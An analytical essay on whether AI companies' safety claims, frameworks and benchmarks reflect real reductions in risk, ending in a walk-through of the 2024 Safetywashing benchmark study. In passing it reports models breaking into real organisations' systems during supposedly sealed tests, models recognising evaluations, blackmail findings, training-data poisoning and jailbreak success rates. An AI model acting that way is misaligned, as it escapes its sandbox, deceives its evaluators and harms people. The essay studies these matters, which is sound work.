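# Do AI Safety Claims Track Real Reductions in Risk?

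## What would show that a safety claim tracks lower risk?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI build general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly operate computers with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and a model acting on its own could do damage that nobody asked for. The companies therefore publish a lot about safety. They say that they test models before release, that a filter stops most dangerous requests, or that the remaining danger is small. Governments and oversight boards make similar statements about their own rules and institutes. A *safety claim* is a public statement that a system, practice or rule is safe or lowers risk.

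Few people outside an AI company can check its safety claims, because the company holds the models, the full test results and the usage logs. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The evidence a reader would need instead depends on what the company has claimed.

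### The documents and the people who check them

Safety claims appear mostly in a few kinds of document. A *system card* accompanies a new model and reports the model's tests, safeguards and known problems. A *safety framework* is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is one. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections, and responses can range from restricting access to pausing development. A *risk report* is a company's argument about how much risk its models pose at a given time. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models together, including those it runs only internally, and assess safeguards as well as capabilities.

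*Third-party evaluators* are organisations outside a company that test its models or review its safety practices. The one that appears most often in this field is METR, an American non-profit. Its access varies from job to job. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked only for minor changes. Two weeks later, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. *Governance bodies* are the government institutes, regulators, international forums and company boards with a mandate to oversee AI safety. One example is the UK AI Security Institute, which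 tests models for the British government.

Nearly all of this is recent. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments, which they kept unevenly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the risk report format, published in October 2025 with a review by METR. A month later, in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, more than half of them announced that year. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and published its first regular risk report under it. Four companies took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the AI agents they use internally. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a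 voluntary White House accord on AI safety.

### Three kinds of claim

Some claims describe what an organisation does, typically "we test before release." In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it publishes a system card with each model release and manually vets users who receive exemptions from its weapons filters. Anyone can check the system cards against the list of releases. The evidence of vetting is inside the company, so checking that claim would require records of every exemption, or the word of an inspector who had seen them. Full coverage is difficult to establish because the company may have failed to follow a practice in places it forgot to check. Even complete records would prove only that the vetting took place, not that it lowered risk.

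Other claims describe how a model or safeguard performs, such as "it refuses 99% of such requests". Developers report figures like this for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that the reported success rate of these attacks had fallen somewhat for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

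An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try were independent, a 50% chance of success in ten tries would correspond to a chance of just under 7% in one. A company could then truthfully report that its model resists 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who tried ten times would have a 50% chance of succeeding. Similarly, a safeguard that refuses 99% of requests would fail at least once in a hundred tries 63% of the time. These calculations leave out that real attackers learn from each refusal. Evidence for a claim about a safeguard would therefore need to come from a test on the system the public uses, against people who adapt, with the number of tries stated. The test would also have to be repeated as attacks improve.

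Claims about what a model cannot do need a different test. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give *uplift* to well-resourced teams trying to make novel chemical or biological weapons. Uplift is how much more a person achieves at a harmful task with a model than without it. The natural test is to compare similar people working with and without the model, on tasks close enough to the real one to be informative.

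Finally, some claims are about remaining risk, the danger left after every practice and safeguard has been applied. Anthropic's February report made four such claims. The company rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would use the models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from automated research and development "very low", and the risk from novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty".

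To support such a rating, a company has to estimate who might cause the harm, how often they would try, how often they would get past all the safeguards at once, and how bad the result would be. Tests and records supply some of these quantities, but seldom the number of attempts or the size of the damage. Bengio and colleagues note that many safety frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to their possible effects in the world. A company can therefore have good evidence for its claims about practice and safeguards but little for its claim about remaining risk.

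### Risk, baseline and reduction

*Risk* is how likely a harm is, multiplied by how bad it would be, over a stated period. Without the period the number is meaningless, since a small risk per month becomes considerable over a decade. The *baseline* is what the risk would have been without the measure in question. Any reduction is from that baseline, and can be relative (a percentage of it) or absolute (the number of harms avoided).

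Total harm can rise even when a safeguard makes each attempt at misuse less likely to succeed. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts in a year to misuse a model for some crime, 10% succeed, and every success does the same damage. The company then adds a safeguard that cuts the success rate to 1%. Meanwhile, the model becomes popular and attempts rise to 20,000 a year, so the number of successes doubles from 100 to 200.

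| | Attempts | Success rate | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Later year, with the safeguard | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Later year, without the safeguard | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |

A safeguard can work while total harm rises. If attempts to cause harm grow from 1,000 to 20,000 while a safeguard cuts their success rate from 10% to 1%, harms double from 100 to 200. Without the safeguard, the 20,000 attempts would have caused 2,000 harms, so it prevents 1,800 of them. Harms would have stayed at or below the old level only if attempts had grown to no more than 10,000. It would be accurate to report either a 90% reduction, compared with having no safeguard, or a doubling of risk, compared with the earlier period.

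The baseline of 2,000 is right only if the model would have spread just as widely without the safeguard. If the company would instead have held the model back until it had one, and attempts would have stayed at 1,000, then the right baseline is 100 harms, and the safeguard and the release it made possible together added another 100. Test results cannot settle which baseline is right, because that depends on what the company would have done without the safeguard.

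Real risk assessments involve similar choices. Anthropic considers both the "marginal" risk of its systems, meaning what they add to the risk from other developers' systems, and an "absolute" risk, meaning what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like its own. (This sense of "absolute" is unrelated to absolute reduction.) A company's marginal risk can be close to zero simply because its competitors sell equally dangerous systems. A low risk rating also doesn't show that risk has fallen. When Anthropic assessed the risk of harmful misaligned behaviour from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models.

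### Promises kept and purposes missed

Researchers who study organisations described this problem long before AI companies faced it. They call the gap between an organisation's stated policies and what really happens "decoupling". In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that scholars had concentrated on the *policy–practice gap*, where an organisation does not do what it says it does, and neglected the *means–ends gap*, where it does exactly what it promised but does not achieve the promise's purpose. They thought the means–ends gap was more common and more consequential. They also argued that when nobody can see clearly whether the means serve the end, organisations become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and often divert resources from their core goals.

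*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nestlé put real effort into monitoring child labour in its cocoa supply chain, including local training. Many years later, child labour on the farms had not fallen substantially. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring system existed would have passed the company.

A safety claim can fail at either gap. Anthropic's February report listed real-time filters among its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. The company later found that the filters were off on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The lapse affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is a policy–practice gap, but it does not by itself show that the lapse did any harm. Anthropic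 thought it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other problems of this kind remained unknown, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

The means–ends gap is harder to detect, because the company has done everything on its checklist. It might, for example, run every test in its framework on a model that behaves differently when tested. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes the announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks. An outsider with access could in principle confirm the delay, but how much risk it removes depends on what the company's staff manage to fix in that time.

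Closer monitoring helps mostly with the gap between policy and practice. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals (two in mining, one in water and one in tobacco) through 81 interviews and 70 documents. In the two that came closer to their social goals, managers learned what was happening in each place and adapted their practices. The other two focused on applying the same practices everywhere. Four companies are a small sample, and the researchers judged success by what managers and the intended beneficiaries perceived, so the result is suggestive at most for AI. The researchers also point out that outsiders can check uniform procedures more easily than experiments, which is a problem for anyone designing oversight.

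AI companies seem to do little to check whether their safety measures reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

### Harms too rare to count

For common harms, we can count how often they occur and compare the count with a credible baseline, though this is laborious. The harms that risk reports mostly cover, such as an engineered pandemic, are too rare for this method. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a new safeguard halves it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe rises from 97% to 98.5%, so three such years would provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with the usual 95% confidence would take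 about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

So people use substitutes, most commonly tests before release, which produce a number quickly and without hurting anyone. But conditions in a test differ from conditions in use, and a model may be able to tell them apart, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. If so, good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

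Near misses are another substitute for counting disasters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes one from October 1962, when American ships dropped depth charges around a Soviet submarine off Cuba. The submarine's captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the commander of the flotilla, who happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it. No nuclear war occurred that year, so anyone who counted only wars would badly underestimate the danger.

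The number of known near misses, however, depends on how hard someone looks for them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that the company believed were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe. The later result deserves more weight than the first, but the number of known incidents rose by a third between July and September without any change in how the models behaved.

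Evaluators can also measure how much time, skill and money an attacker needs. This comes closer to measuring risk than a refusal rate does, because the effort required affects both how many people try and how many succeed. Some attacks seem to take little effort. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it produce unwanted outputs in response to particular prompts. They also report that people who download an open model can undo some attempts to remove its harmful knowledge if they train it further on fewer than 100 examples. To estimate risk from effort, evaluators still have to guess how many people would make that effort.

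Every claim about remaining catastrophic risk relies somewhere on expert judgement. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims across all situations. It based this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training it actually used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. It rated such aims "unlikely" on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Four moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, provided that they could fail independently. If models can recognise tests, the assessment of behaviour is weaker evidence, and so perhaps is the experience with earlier models, which came partly from the same sort of assessment. Readers cannot calculate from words such as "unlikely" how much confidence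 would then remain.

Critics may fault a safety claim for different reasons. The claim may be false, as Anthropic in effect found its own "very low" rating for February to be. It may be unsupported. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating for automated research, which leaves open whether the risk was very low. Or the claim may be true but tell a reader little about risk. For example, Anthropic states in its *Public Benefit Report* that security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. That may well have prevented a great deal of harm, but estimating how much would require knowing how many of the flaws have since been repaired and how many of them attackers would otherwise have found.

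## Why do critics say AI safety work mainly reassures?

Some critics object to more than particular safety claims. They think that AI safety work as a whole, with its policies, tests and summits, does more to calm people than to protect them. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. People outside an AI company cannot see for themselves how safe its models are.
2. They therefore look for signs of care, such as a published policy, a safety team or an outside test.
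3. A company can produce these signs more cheaply than it can make its models safe.
4. Companies that want public trust therefore produce plenty of signs, whether or not the signs lower risk.
5. People who feel reassured press less hard for measures that would lower risk.

The critics' argument doesn't require anyone to lie. The people who run a test may believe in it, as long as the public gives a company about as much credit for a cheap sign of safety as for an expensive protection. The most important step in the argument is the last one, that reassurance removes the pressure for something better. This is why even work that lowers risk slightly could leave the world worse off. Without that effect, useless safety work would merely waste money.

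The claim about cost does not hold for every measure. A *costly signal* is an action that a company with no real concern for safety would find too expensive to imitate. Outsiders learn more about a company's concern for safety when it keeps a profitable model off the market for months than when it publishes a policy document.

### Older versions of the argument

*Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on an internet forum, proposed the term "safetywashing" for the AI version of what environmentalists call greenwashing. The oil company Chevron, for example, owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though the author took these figures from one book and checked only that they were plausible. The post's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to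 operate all kinds of software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The author guessed that the project did more harm than good, but had not talked to anyone who worked there.

*Safetywashing* now usually means presenting something as progress on safety when it does not specifically improve safety. A commenter remembered hearing the word among AI ethics researchers in 2018. A second forum post, in January 2023, described how a company might set up a safety team and show it to journalists without giving it much power. Researchers later used the word as the title of a study of safety benchmarks.

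The 2022 post also mentions hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs save hotels money on laundry, but the author thought they probably also help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. So even if critics prove that a company had a selfish motive for a safety measure, they still have to find out whether the measure works.

Scholars had studied similar behaviour in other fields. Auditing spread quickly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, and auditors began to inspect medicine, teaching and environmental records as well as company accounts. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. According to a summary of his research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university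 research, risks that were easy to audit got more attention than difficult and complex ones. Firms also neglected the danger from their links with each other, as the financial crisis showed. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputed Power's account, though she granted that his terms had spread far beyond accounting.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US civil rights laws. *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about her 1992 and 1999 articles, describes how their responses varied at first. Some succeeded as visible signs of effort, and other employers copied them until they became normal. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that courts then deferred to the structures employers had set up, which in effect let employers help decide what obeying the law meant. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*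 (2019), a review of the book, says these structures appeared to prohibit discrimination but did little to change it.

Edelman thought this happens more easily when a law is vague and there is no clear measure of its results. AI safety meets both conditions. Researchers can at least count whom an employer hires and promotes to find out whether a grievance procedure has changed much, but they have no similar way to check whether safety work has reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

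### Critics who fear losing control of AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit known for warning that AI more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote for themselves, not for MIRI as a whole.

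The reviewers compared AI development to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones you can't detect yet. The companies' frameworks did best with known dangers and had almost nothing on unknown ones. None specified how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. The reviewers wanted companies to publish their estimates of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are, and how often their tests miss a dangerous ability. They pointed out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

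Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, and the reviewers also thought it should have written "we assess to pose". The difference matters because a test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Readers of the original wording may believe that the safeguards cover every dangerous model, when they cover only those that the company's tests identify.

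Anthropic's policy had a more serious gap. It called for a compelling case that there was no substantial danger outside the company's tests, but it left out highly persuasive AI because, Anthropic wrote, that ability was not yet understood well enough. The auditors Power described also left aside whatever was hard to assess.

The reviewers also praised Anthropic for admitting that tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and Google DeepMind for covering models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. They suspected that companies avoid honest estimates because these would scare off investors and alarm politicians, but admitted that they could only guess how much was due to mistakes and how much to motives. Their review is good evidence that the companies' confidence was unsupported, but it cannot show how large the risk was, because they read policies and did not test models.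 Anthropic's risk reports now rate the remaining risk, though in words, not the numbers the reviewers had asked for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, had already answered the demand for rigour. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) noted that risk assessments for nuclear plants cover only accidents that damage the reactor core. The dangers of future AI are much broader, and there are no past incidents or statistics to estimate them from. Mature methods could take decades, and AI companies will not wait. He therefore wanted companies to develop safety frameworks as they develop software, by publishing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. In his view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists open questions and eventually resolves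 them, than to complain of a lack of rigour.

Both sides agree that nobody understands these risks well. Collman and colleagues conclude that a company should write down its best estimate of the risk and stop if the estimate is too high. Karnofsky expects that companies will not stop, so he looks for ways to reduce risk in the meantime.

Karnofsky is not a neutral witness. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025. He then led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped an implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risk acceptably low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had always thought of the original as a first version. A commenter there objected that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and told people to hold the company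 to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. This weakens his defence, because Anthropic let people believe that a draft was a promise, which made it more reassuring. The number of revisions is also a poor measure of progress, since a company can revise a policy to weaken it.

His post nevertheless contains evidence for both sides. He believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) on questions about chemical and biological weapons. If so, a policy that outsiders could have taken for a gesture changed what engineers built. But he also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think this pressure led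 the company to make unreasonable decisions, but it is close to what Collman and colleagues had suspected.

### Tests, bad news and the law

In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (March 2026), an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, attacks outside testing of AI models. The adviser argues that testing a model before release lowers risk only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and knew of no model that a company had been forced to block, delay or restrict because of an outside test. The adviser also argues that testing takes money and people away from the campaign for laws, and that it leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when companies ought to prove that it isn't.

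The last step of the reassurance argument depends on how much safety work changes the chance of stronger regulation. Suppose a law would cut the risk of some disaster by 40% and has a 50% chance of passing. On average, risk falls to 80% of its original level. Now add voluntary testing, which cuts risk by 5% but makes lawmakers complacent, so the law's chance of passing drops to 30%. Risk is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4), or about 84% of the original level, which is higher than it would be without the tests, even though the tests work. If the tests instead gave lawmakers a basis for the law and raised its chance of passing to 60%, risk would fall to about 72%. With these figures, testing increases overall risk only if it lowers the law's chance of passing below about 39%.

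Defenders of this work think testing and voluntary policies help laws pass. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* listed laws in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea, and believed evaluators had helped get some of them passed. The commenter compared AI with medicines, which American drug makers did not have to prove safe and effective before sale until 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules. *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* also predicted that company policies would make effective regulation easier, though voluntary action would not be enough.

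That prediction has partly come true. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky has found that lawmakers are much more willing to require what companies already do. But he thinks no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause in given circumstances. Lawmakers have mostly turned companies' practice of having a safety policy into a legal requirement. Edelman's work suggests a less hopeful reading, that the companies have taught governments what to accept as compliance. Nobody has estimated how likely stricter laws would have been without the frameworks, so the most important number in the calculation above is unknown.

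Companies also publish worrying findings. ControlAI's adviser, a critic of AI companies, mentions using Anthropic's own results on blackmail by AI models to warn people. Anthropic has also disclosed its models' break-ins and its missing weapons filters. A company that wanted only to calm the public would have withheld such findings wherever it could.

This evidence counts against the claim that safety work is nothing but reassurance. It counts less against a milder version of that claim, because companies choose much of what they disclose and when, candour can itself win trust, and some critics regard warnings about powerful AI as a form of advertising. Disclosing bad news is better evidence of real concern when the company then changes a model or delays a release to its own disadvantage.

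### Critics who worry about present harms

Other critics think the fear of losing control is itself part of the problem. In November 2023, politicians and technology companies met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece presenting the views of Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, criticised the summit for dwelling on superintelligence, which Dobbe considers science fiction. He argued that this focus distracts from the harms and human rights violations that researchers have already documented. If he is right, the calculations that Collman and colleagues want would distract from them too.

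Dobbe makes a separate engineering objection, which is that companies try to make the model safe, but harm comes from the way a model interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings. Reliable software can still be dangerous in use. He therefore called the companies' methods a "safety veneer" and expected certificates for models to fail as well. His example was the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative. Nine people died despite the industry's certification system. Dobbe prefers system safety, an approach from aviation and nuclear energy in which engineers study the whole operation.

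Dobbe offers no evidence that an AI company has retested a model in this way, and he doesn't measure how much attention the summit took from other harms. Events since 2023 support only part of his view. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed were possible only because its tests were not properly sealed off, which was a failure in the model's surroundings, where Dobbe had told engineers to look. But he also wrote that the real safety risks of complex models have nothing to do with their "capabilities", and models that break into organisations' systems are dangerous because they are capable.

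### More rules and less control

Frimpong (2026) proposes in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that, as regulation grows, an organisation can add visible oversight structures, such as committees and ethics policies, while losing real power over what its AI systems do. He calls the structures "governance formalisation" and the real power "governance control", and describes four ways this might happen.

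In Frimpong's account, a useless committee reduces an organisation's control over its AI, whereas in ordinary decoupling it would leave that control unchanged. One reason is that authority is divided. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, technical staff run the system, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers handle liability and another team looks after the data, so it may be unclear who can switch the system off. Organisations may also set up committees that have no veto. They may come to depend on outside suppliers for their AI and even for their compliance tools, while remaining responsible for the results. Every extra review also slows the response when something goes wrong.

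Frimpong makes clear that he has not tested any of his six propositions. Testing them would be hard because complicated AI systems are difficult to control and also attract more rules, so more rules would coincide with weaker control even if the rules did no harm. A fair test would compare similar organisations before and after a new rule, perhaps by timing how long each takes to suspend a faulty system. Frimpong wants regulators to check whether somebody in the organisation has the power and the technical access to intervene, and he does not argue against regulation itself.

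His examples are banks, hospitals and public agencies that use AI, not the companies that build it. AI developers own their models, so dependence on a supplier is less of a problem for them. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic even suggests the opposite effect. Protecting against jailbreaks required many teams with different managers and priorities to cooperate, and the policy brought one responsible officer into their decisions. However, this is one insider's view of one company, and the filters were still off on the contractors' platforms.

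### What each side predicts

Both sides can cite Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy as support, which is a good reason to prefer predictions made beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, claimed the revision proved he was right to call the policy empty, but a reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so in advance. Another critic's comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, online by March 2025, called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading and predicted that the company would not in practice pause to wait for sufficient safeguards.

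Karnofsky partly agrees with the critics. He thinks a commitment that a company adopts only to look good will have little or no effect, and that the company will abandon it once keeping it would clearly hurt. But at companies where many people care about safety, he expects public goals to change what gets built, provided the goals are achievable. He also hopes outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and so push companies to improve them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will instead use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

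| Evidence | If safety work mainly reassures | If it is an early version of real protection |
|---|---|---|
| Revised policies | Companies drop the requirements that are about to cost them most | Companies resolve open questions and add protections that work |
| Bad test results | Companies publish them and release the model on schedule | Companies change the model, restrict it or delay it |
| New laws | Governments require the documents that companies already publish | Governments go on to require specific protections |
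| Harm | Measures make little difference compared with the baseline | Harm falls compared with the baseline |

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is an early test of that view. Six weeks is short compared with the pause, possibly years long, that he thought the old policy could have required. How credible a signal of its commitment to safety the delay is depends on how far competitors move ahead in that time and on what Anthropic changes before it resumes training.

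## Do safety test scores measure safety?

Benchmark scores are among the easiest signs of safety for a company to publish. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a company's last model scored 70% on a benchmark for truthfulness and its new one scores 80%, the company can report progress on safety. But the new model may simply know more, in which case the score would have risen even if nobody at the company had worked on safety.

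In 2024 Richard Ren and 11 colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, examined how common this problem is. Their study, *Safetywashing*, shares its title with the 2022 forum post. They were interested in *differential safety progress*, meaning technical improvements that raise a model's safety more than its other qualities. A benchmark whose scores rise and fall with general ability cannot detect this kind of progress.

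### How the 2024 study worked

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They separately analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

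They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is

capability score*ᵢ* = w₁B*ᵢ*₁ + w₂B*ᵢ*₂ + … + w₁₂B*ᵢ*₁₂

where B*ᵢ*₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models across all 12 benchmarks, and 78.3% among base models. In other words, a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. The chat models' capability scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

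Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings have nothing to do with each other. When no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models:

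| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Capability rank | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 52 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | −1 | 55 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | −3 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only C and D change places, so the last column adds up to 2 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Ren and colleagues would write this as 90%.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

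About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers called anything below 40% low. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What a high score is meant to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
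| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoids stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
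| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

MT-Bench has 80 conversations, and another AI model scores them in a way meant to match human preferences. Many researchers treated it as a test of *alignment*, or how well a model does what people want. But people prefer answers from more capable models, and MT-Bench scores had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore improve its alignment score just by training a bigger model. GPQA is in the table because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

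On tests of ethics, more capable models were better at recognising what is right, but they flattered users more and behaved somewhat worse in the games. Scores on older robustness tests that use tricky or altered text mostly correlated with capability (81.5% for one called ANLI), but scores on jailbreak tests did not. One could have argued beforehand that both kinds of test measure something separate from capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that developers should measure the correlation for every new safety benchmark, because arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure had been a poor guide to the results.

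The study's clearest example is *calibration*, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that is 70% sure of each answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A more knowledgeable model that is 95% sure and right 95% of the time is no better calibrated, but its score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%, so developers can use it to compare calibration across models of different ability.

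### What a correlation can show

A high correlation means that if we already know how capable a model is, we learn little more from its safety score. A model with a higher score may still be safer. If it repeats fewer misconceptions, for example, it will mislead fewer people, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this, and suggest that safety researchers leave such problems to ordinary progress in capabilities and work on those that will persist. But a company that credits its safety work with the whole rise in a score ignores how much the score would have risen anyway.

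A better score on one property doesn't show that total risk has fallen, since a larger model that does better on TruthfulQA probably also knows more about biological weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly says that one could reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

The study compared different models, so its results provide little evidence about tests of the same model before and after a change. If a model's score improves after engineers add a safety measure and its general ability stays the same, greater ability cannot explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues thought it would not be enough to have a rule that researchers should use a benchmark only in this way, because people tend to drift back to comparing models. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting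 a part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result when its creators had included that part only for contrast. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as the researchers point out. Random numbers would have a correlation near zero with capability. Mixing unlike tests can also produce a correlation near zero. *SSP-Bench* (2026) describes a combined score from nine safety tests that had a correlation of −0.04 with a new test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Some of the nine tested refusal, but others tested whether a model could moderate content, and the moderation tests ranked the models in roughly the opposite order. When the combined score included only the refusal tests, the correlation was 0.85.

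The sample was also small. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about −11% to 61% for the CrowS-Pairs correlation, so this benchmark could track capability fairly closely. The true uncertainty is larger, because the approximation assumes the models are independent, and eight of the 26 belong to one family, Qwen1.5.

### Newer models and other tests

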